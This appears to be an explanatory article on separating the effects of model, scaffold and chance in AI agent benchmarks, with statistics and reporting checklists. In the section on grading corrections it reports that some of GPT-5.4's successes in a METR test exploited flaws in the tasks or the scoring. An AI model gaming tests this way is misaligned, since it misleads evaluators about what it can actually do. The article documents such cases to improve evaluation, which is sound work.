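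Other choices favored METR's scaffolds. In preliminary tests, Opus 4.5 had done better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so each commercial scaffold was compared with the better of METR's two. The test also left out a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had trained specifically for Codex. The researcher doubted that using that version would more than double the time horizon, but even a doubling would be a large change.

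Some of the agents' behavior came from scaffolds designed for people to supervise. In Codex, GPT-5 often ended by offering to do more work, although no user was there to reply. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 once completed a four-step plan, found that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. A supervising programmer would have asked for another try, so the test may understate how useful these scaffolds are in ordinary work.

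METR's result agrees with what Liu and Han found for mature coding scaffolds. It conflicts with Epoch AI's broader claim, in its review of SWE-bench Verified, that the scaffold determines performance as much as the model does. It also looks very different from the 36-point gap on CORE-Bench, although both tests moved Opus 4.5 to Claude Code. METR's original scaffolds already suited the model, while CORE-Agent apparently didn't.

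METR's estimates have changed for other reasons. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated many models with more tasks and new testing software, and most of the new values fell within the earlier margins of error. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR later lowered its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to about 12, after correcting an error in its statistical modeling of the same attempts. A reply to the critical essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* concedes that the benchmark had too few long tasks to give a precise estimate for a model that strong.

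### Two Pokémon players

In 2025, many people watched two livestreams of AI models playing early Pokémon games. An Anthropic employee ran the stream of Claude, which struggled for weeks in the first half of the game. Independent developer Joel Zhang ran the stream of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which finished the game in May. Viewers took this as evidence that Gemini was the better player.

The scaffolds gave the models different help. Gemini received a map of the areas it had explored and a text description of its surroundings taken from the game's memory. It could also call separate agents to find routes and solve boulder puzzles. Claude relied more on its own notes, a simpler navigation tool and screenshots, which it often misread. Zhang asked viewers not to treat the broadcast as a benchmark, because the two models had different tools and information.

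Zhang also kept improving the scaffold during the first playthrough, which took about 813 hours. A second playthrough with the finished scaffold took about 407. The time halved without a new model, but one playthrough of each kind is too few to tell how much of the drop was luck. Neither broadcast ran both models in the same scaffold, so there is no way to calculate how much of Gemini's lead came from the model.

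### A forecast of the elicitation gap

In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast that by the start of 2026, agents with little elicitation would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified and the best agents would solve 87%. The 33-point gap is their prediction of how much elicitation would matter.

Published scores suggest that one figure was too high and the other too low. GPT-5 mini, a small and cheap model released in August 2025, scored 59.9% with the plain command line of the Bash Only leaderboard. The highest Claude launch score by the start of 2026 was 82.0%, for Sonnet 4.5 with several attempts. The gap is only 22 points, even between a small model in a minimal scaffold and a stronger model with extra attempts, and some of it comes from the difference between the models. On this benchmark at least, newer models depended less on their scaffolds than the forecast assumed.

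### Which scores get a second look

People tend to re-examine a score when it looks odd. On CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 scored 9 points below its predecessor, which raised suspicion. If it had scored 60%, a believable improvement, the faulty grading and unsuitable scaffold might have gone unnoticed for longer. The well-known cases are therefore more dramatic than average, and counting them can't show how often published scores are wrong or by how much. METR's scaffold test is more informative about this, because METR was checking a standing method and published the result even though little had changed.

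Even careful re-examinations usually look for errors in only one direction. HAL's team regraded answers that the automatic grader had rejected, which could only raise the score, while METR's maintainers reviewed repairs that the tests had accepted, which could only lower it. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 10 of 100 answers and wrongly accepts another 10. The total is correct because the errors cancel, but someone who checks only the rejections or only the acceptances will make it wrong by 10 points.

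## How to design and report a test that separates the three

A test that separates the effects of the model, the scaffold and chance has to be planned before the first attempt, because an analyst can't recover results for a pairing of model and scaffold that nobody ran, or measure how much results vary between reruns from single runs. The same steps work for comparing models and for comparing scaffolds.

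1. State the claim. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes the claim that a system can do a kind of task when the setup brings out its best from the claim that one system beats another under the same conditions. The claim should also say which tasks it covers. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency, separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on all similar questions.
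2. Choose the definition of model skill that fits. A claim about models in general needs an average over several scaffolds, and a chart of progress needs one fixed scaffold. A buyer needs the best scaffold available, as does anyone judging whether a model is dangerous.
3. Run every model in every scaffold, with the same tasks, grading and limits. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) does this with 11 models and four scaffolds. It compares scaffolds only when the model is the same, and models only when the scaffold is the same.
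4. Repeat whole runs with nothing changed, preferably on different days. Liu and Han reran all seven of their models, five of them in all three scaffolds.
5. Compare configurations task by task, averaging each task's outcomes over the runs.
6. Report the difference between scaffolds beside the difference between reruns, with an interval for each. A result that isn't significant doesn't show that two scaffolds are equally good. Liu and Han therefore also state whether the 90% interval lies entirely within 2, 3 or 5 points of zero, which rules out larger differences.

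### Reading a small grid

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues that comparisons between models are valid only if the evaluator uses one stated scaffold for all of them or varies the scaffold systematically. Varying it systematically requires at least two models and two scaffolds. The paper's experiment uses three of each, with two runs per configuration on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

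| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The paper reports that scores vary 7.8 times as much between scaffolds as between models. Both averages behind that ratio include the interaction between model and scaffold. With the interaction separated out, the scaffold accounts for 88% of the variation, the model for 3%, and the interaction and chance together for 9%.

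These shares depend heavily on which models and scaffolds are in the grid. The researchers picked three models that scored within a point of each other on a leaderboard. They built scaffolds ranging from one with no error recovery to one that checks its own work and can return to an earlier state. Closely matched models and deliberately unequal scaffolds will nearly always produce a large share for scaffolds. The researchers don't claim that the ratio is universal, and they list how to measure the distance between two scaffolds as an open problem. Until someone solves it, the best an evaluator can do is choose models and scaffolds similar to the ones the claim is about.

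The paper also counts six rank reversals in nine comparisons. Three of them depend on a half-point lead, which is one task in one of the two runs. A count of reversals means little unless each lead comes with a margin of error.

The reruns in this grid are surprisingly consistent, with the two totals differing by at most one task in all nine configurations. If 10% of outcomes flipped between runs, agreement this close would occur in about one in 10,000 such grids, so it would be unwise to plan another test assuming noise this low.

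### The number of runs

Suppose scores from reruns have a standard deviation of s points, and the test should detect a true difference of d points between two configurations. The average of n runs has a standard error of s/√n, so the difference between two such averages has a standard error of s√(2/n).

At the usual 5% level, an observed difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, about half of all experiments would miss it. To detect it 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because a normally distributed result falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 20% of the time. This gives:

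d = (1.96 + 0.84) × s√(2/n)

Solving for n gives the number of runs needed for each configuration:

n = 2(s/d)² × (1.96 + 0.84)²

The table applies the formula to the lowest, median and highest standard deviations that Bjarnason and colleagues measured.

| True difference | s = 0.7 | s = 1.5 | s = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

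The formula assumes that s is known. One or two runs are too few to check s from the total scores, so evaluators who make only that many have to rely on earlier data or on a small pilot that measures the flip rate, which determines s. For Claude Opus 5 on the 113 tasks of Deep-SWE, s is about 2.9 points, so detecting a 2-point difference from an equally noisy model would take 33 runs of each. On SWE-bench Verified, its s is only 0.4 points, so one run of each would be enough.

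Detecting an interaction takes more runs than detecting a difference between two configurations. The change in model A's lead over model B from one scaffold to another is calculated from four averages instead of two, which doubles the variance. At s = 1.5, detecting a 2-point change takes 18 runs of each of the four configurations.

All these numbers apply only to the tasks and scaffolds tested. Thirty-six runs can establish that A beats B by a point on these 500 tasks, but whether A would win on 500 others may still be quite uncertain.

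### Miller's advice and what agents add

Much of the current statistical advice goes back to Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which applied the methods of experimental design to question-and-answer tests of language models. Miller's formula gives the number of questions, N, needed to detect a difference d, here written as a proportion:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / d²

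Here ω² is the variance across questions of the true gap between the models. The σ² terms are each model's average rerun variance on a single question, and K is the number of answers per question. Leaving out ω² and solving for K gives the formula for the number of runs.

In one example, Miller assumes no rerun noise and calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. This is too high because Miller uses 1/9 for ω², while the stated assumptions (success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1 for both models, with a correlation of 0.5) give 1/12, which lowers the requirement to 727. The practical advice hardly changes, since most agent benchmarks have fewer questions than either number.

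Miller also recommends paired comparisons and several answers per question, and warns about questions that come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Allowing for this grouping tripled the standard error. Repair tasks from the same software project need the same correction.

Setting the temperature to 0 does not necessarily make results more precise. Suppose a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, it gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the variance within questions but triples the variance between them, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single answer is unchanged, and repeating the test can no longer reduce any of it.

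This advice is harder to apply to agents. For a multiple-choice question, Miller can eliminate sampling noise by using the probability that the model gives to the right answer. An agent reaches its result after dozens of model calls, so no such probability is available, and the evaluator has to make repeated attempts. Those attempts cost far more than short answers, and they aren't independent if they share a slow server. Miller's formula also has no term for the scaffold, so for a claim about models in general, the evaluator has to add one for the model-scaffold interaction.

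### One budget spent three ways

Suppose an evaluator has run models A and B once on each of 300 tasks in one scaffold, and can make four times as many attempts. The additional attempts could be used for more runs per task, more tasks or more scaffolds.

To compare the options, we assume that 15% of each model's outcomes flip between runs. A's true lead over B varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, and its overall lead varies between scaffolds with a standard deviation of 4 points. These values are invented but plausible. The table shows the standard error of A's measured lead, in points, for three increasingly broad claims.

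| Design for each model | Same tasks, same scaffolds | Similar tasks, same scaffolds | Similar tasks, other scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tasks, 1 run, 1 scaffold | 2.2 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| 300 tasks, 4 runs, 1 scaffold | 1.1 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| 1,200 tasks, 1 run, 1 scaffold | 1.1 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| 300 tasks, 1 run, 4 scaffolds | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.9 |

For example, the 2.9 in the bottom row comes from a total variance of 0.000825, the sum of 0.09/300 for the tasks, 0.0016/4 for the scaffolds and 0.15/1,200 for rerun noise.

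For a claim about only the benchmark's own tasks and the tested scaffolds, the three larger designs are equally precise because they contain the same number of attempts. For a claim about similar work in the same scaffold, adding tasks improves precision the most. For a claim about the models in general, quadrupling the runs lowers the standard error only from 4.9 to 4.5 points, while adding three scaffolds lowers it to 2.9. Even with the added scaffolds, the smallest difference the test would reliably detect is about 8 points (2.8 times the standard error), which is larger than most announced improvements.

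Extra runs are the only option that measures how consistent each configuration is, an advantage the table leaves out. Two scaffolds with two runs each would be a reasonable compromise, with a standard error of 3.5 points for the broadest claim.

### What a report should disclose

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* proposes a "Harness Card", a form that lists the scaffold's settings in seven groups. OpenAI asks for many of the same details, and also for the claim, the budget and the checks for cheating. The table combines both lists with items that have caused problems in published results.

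| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, reasoning effort, provider, and any safeguards that block or reroute requests |
| Scaffold | Release number and every change from the default settings |
| Prompts and tools | Full instructions, tool descriptions and network access |
| Context | Window size, and how the scaffold shortens a long history |
| Limits | Steps, tokens, time and money, and what happens to unfinished work |
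| Attempts | Number per task, and the rule for choosing an answer if there are several |
| Exclusions | Tasks and attempts left out, the reason, and the score if they count as failures |
| Machines | Guaranteed memory, and the level at which the system kills the container |
| Grading | Version of the tests, and any corrections by hand |
| Cost | Total, and per solved task |
| Results | The outcome of every attempt, task by task |

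A report should give the scaffold's version number as well as its name, because popular scaffolds release new versions more than twice a day, according to Liu and Han. They used several releases of Claude Code during their own study and list the version numbers.

Anthropic recommends specifying both the guaranteed memory and the memory ceiling. It advises setting the ceiling high enough to prevent crashes from brief spikes in memory use, but low enough that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a ceiling of three times the recommended resources met both conditions.

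Corrections to the grading can matter more than anything else in the table. OpenAI cites METR's test of GPT-5.4, which first put the model's time horizon at about 13 hours. Reviewers found that some of the model's successes exploited flaws in the tasks or the scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

Reporting the last row takes almost no effort, and it lets other people make paired comparisons later. Disclosure has limits, though, because a reader who learns that two scores came from different scaffolds knows the comparison is doubtful but not how many points to take off.

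Official guidance on evaluating agents is at an early stage. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a voluntary draft covering both models and agents. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers asked NIST to treat reliability as an objective of evaluation. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union, published its own guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. That guidance excludes agent tests and refers readers elsewhere for scaffold design.

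### A common scaffold, the developer's own, or the best one found

Evaluators disagree about which scaffold to use, largely because they are making different claims.

A common scaffold is useful because it removes one explanation for a difference in scores. OpenAI gives METR's time-horizon measurements as a good example, partly because METR re-evaluated models when it changed its testing software.

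Using the same scaffold for every model can still bias the comparison. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long cybersecurity exercises when the scaffold condensed earlier history to keep the relevant parts. A scaffold without that feature would understate what the model can do, and might do so more for one model than another.

A score from even the smallest possible scaffold can't distinguish bad decisions from clerical failures. In the trade-record test from *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, leaving every step to the model revealed differences between models, but the weakest models' scores reflected both bad decisions and clerical failures, such as not copying out the final records correctly.

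Testing each model in its developer's scaffold comes closer to what customers use, but the scores then mix the work of two engineering teams. The developer's scaffold also isn't always the best one for its model. *The Open Agent Leaderboard* ranks complete systems built from five models and five scaffolds on six benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73% in a scaffold based on OpenAI's software kit, 67% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 66% in Smolagents, which cost about half as much per task as either of the others. The leaderboard's developers ran the same models in several scaffolds, so they could examine how much the choice of model mattered, and they still conclude that it explains most of the results.

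OpenAI suggests its own open-source Codex as a fixed scaffold for comparing coding agents. But OpenAI builds Codex for its own models, so using it could favor them over a rival's. A fairer design would run both models in both developers' scaffolds. This is often practical, since Liu and Han ran models from several companies in Claude Code.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* answers two objections to separating these effects. The first is that better models will soon manage their own memory and errors, so the scaffold will stop mattering. The paper replies that scaffolds have become more elaborate as models have improved. This is weak evidence, because elaborate scaffolds don't necessarily score higher, and Liu and Han found only small differences between a minimal scaffold and much larger ones for most models. The second objection is that people use complete systems,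 so dividing the credit between model and scaffold is artificial. The paper accepts this for deployment but points out that readers also use the scores to rank models, which requires dividing the credit. That reply seems right to the extent that people keep drawing conclusions about models from these scores.

In tests of whether a model could do something dangerous, the best scaffold anyone can find matters most, because a low score may only mean that the search for a scaffold was too short. OpenAI cites cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. When performance is still rising at the highest budget tested, the report should describe the score as a lower bound on what the model can do.

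Searching for the best setup can also inflate the score, because the evaluator may tune the setup to quirks of the test tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends recording each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. It also advises grading all models the same way, even when their prompts differ. To estimate how often the model succeeds, rather than whether it can, the evaluator should rerun the best setup on tasks not used in the search.

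### The objection from cost

Whether cost is a serious obstacle to repeated runs depends on the benchmark. Running two configurations nine times each on 500 tasks takes 9,000 attempts. Kapoor and colleagues paid about $1.84 each for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's first 21,730 attempts, and at that price the comparison would cost around $16,600. The 1,800 attempts in the grid of three models and three scaffolds cost $215.79, or 12 cents each, which would put the same comparison at about $1,100.

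Bjarnason and colleagues acknowledge that repeated runs are a burden for academic groups, but argue that decisions based on misleading scores cost more in the long run. That may be true for the field as a whole, but it doesn't help a group that can't pay for the runs.

Such a group can narrow its claim instead. With two runs per configuration and s = 1.5, a test will reliably detect differences of 4.2 points or more, and the group can state in its report that the test cannot reliably detect smaller ones. Crossing models and scaffolds also makes better use of the money, because every run counts toward both comparisons. An evaluator who puts the tasks in random order beforehand can stop when the money runs out. Liu and Han did this with Claude Opus 5.5, their most expensive model, and compared the three scaffolds on the 391 of 447 tasks that all three had completed.
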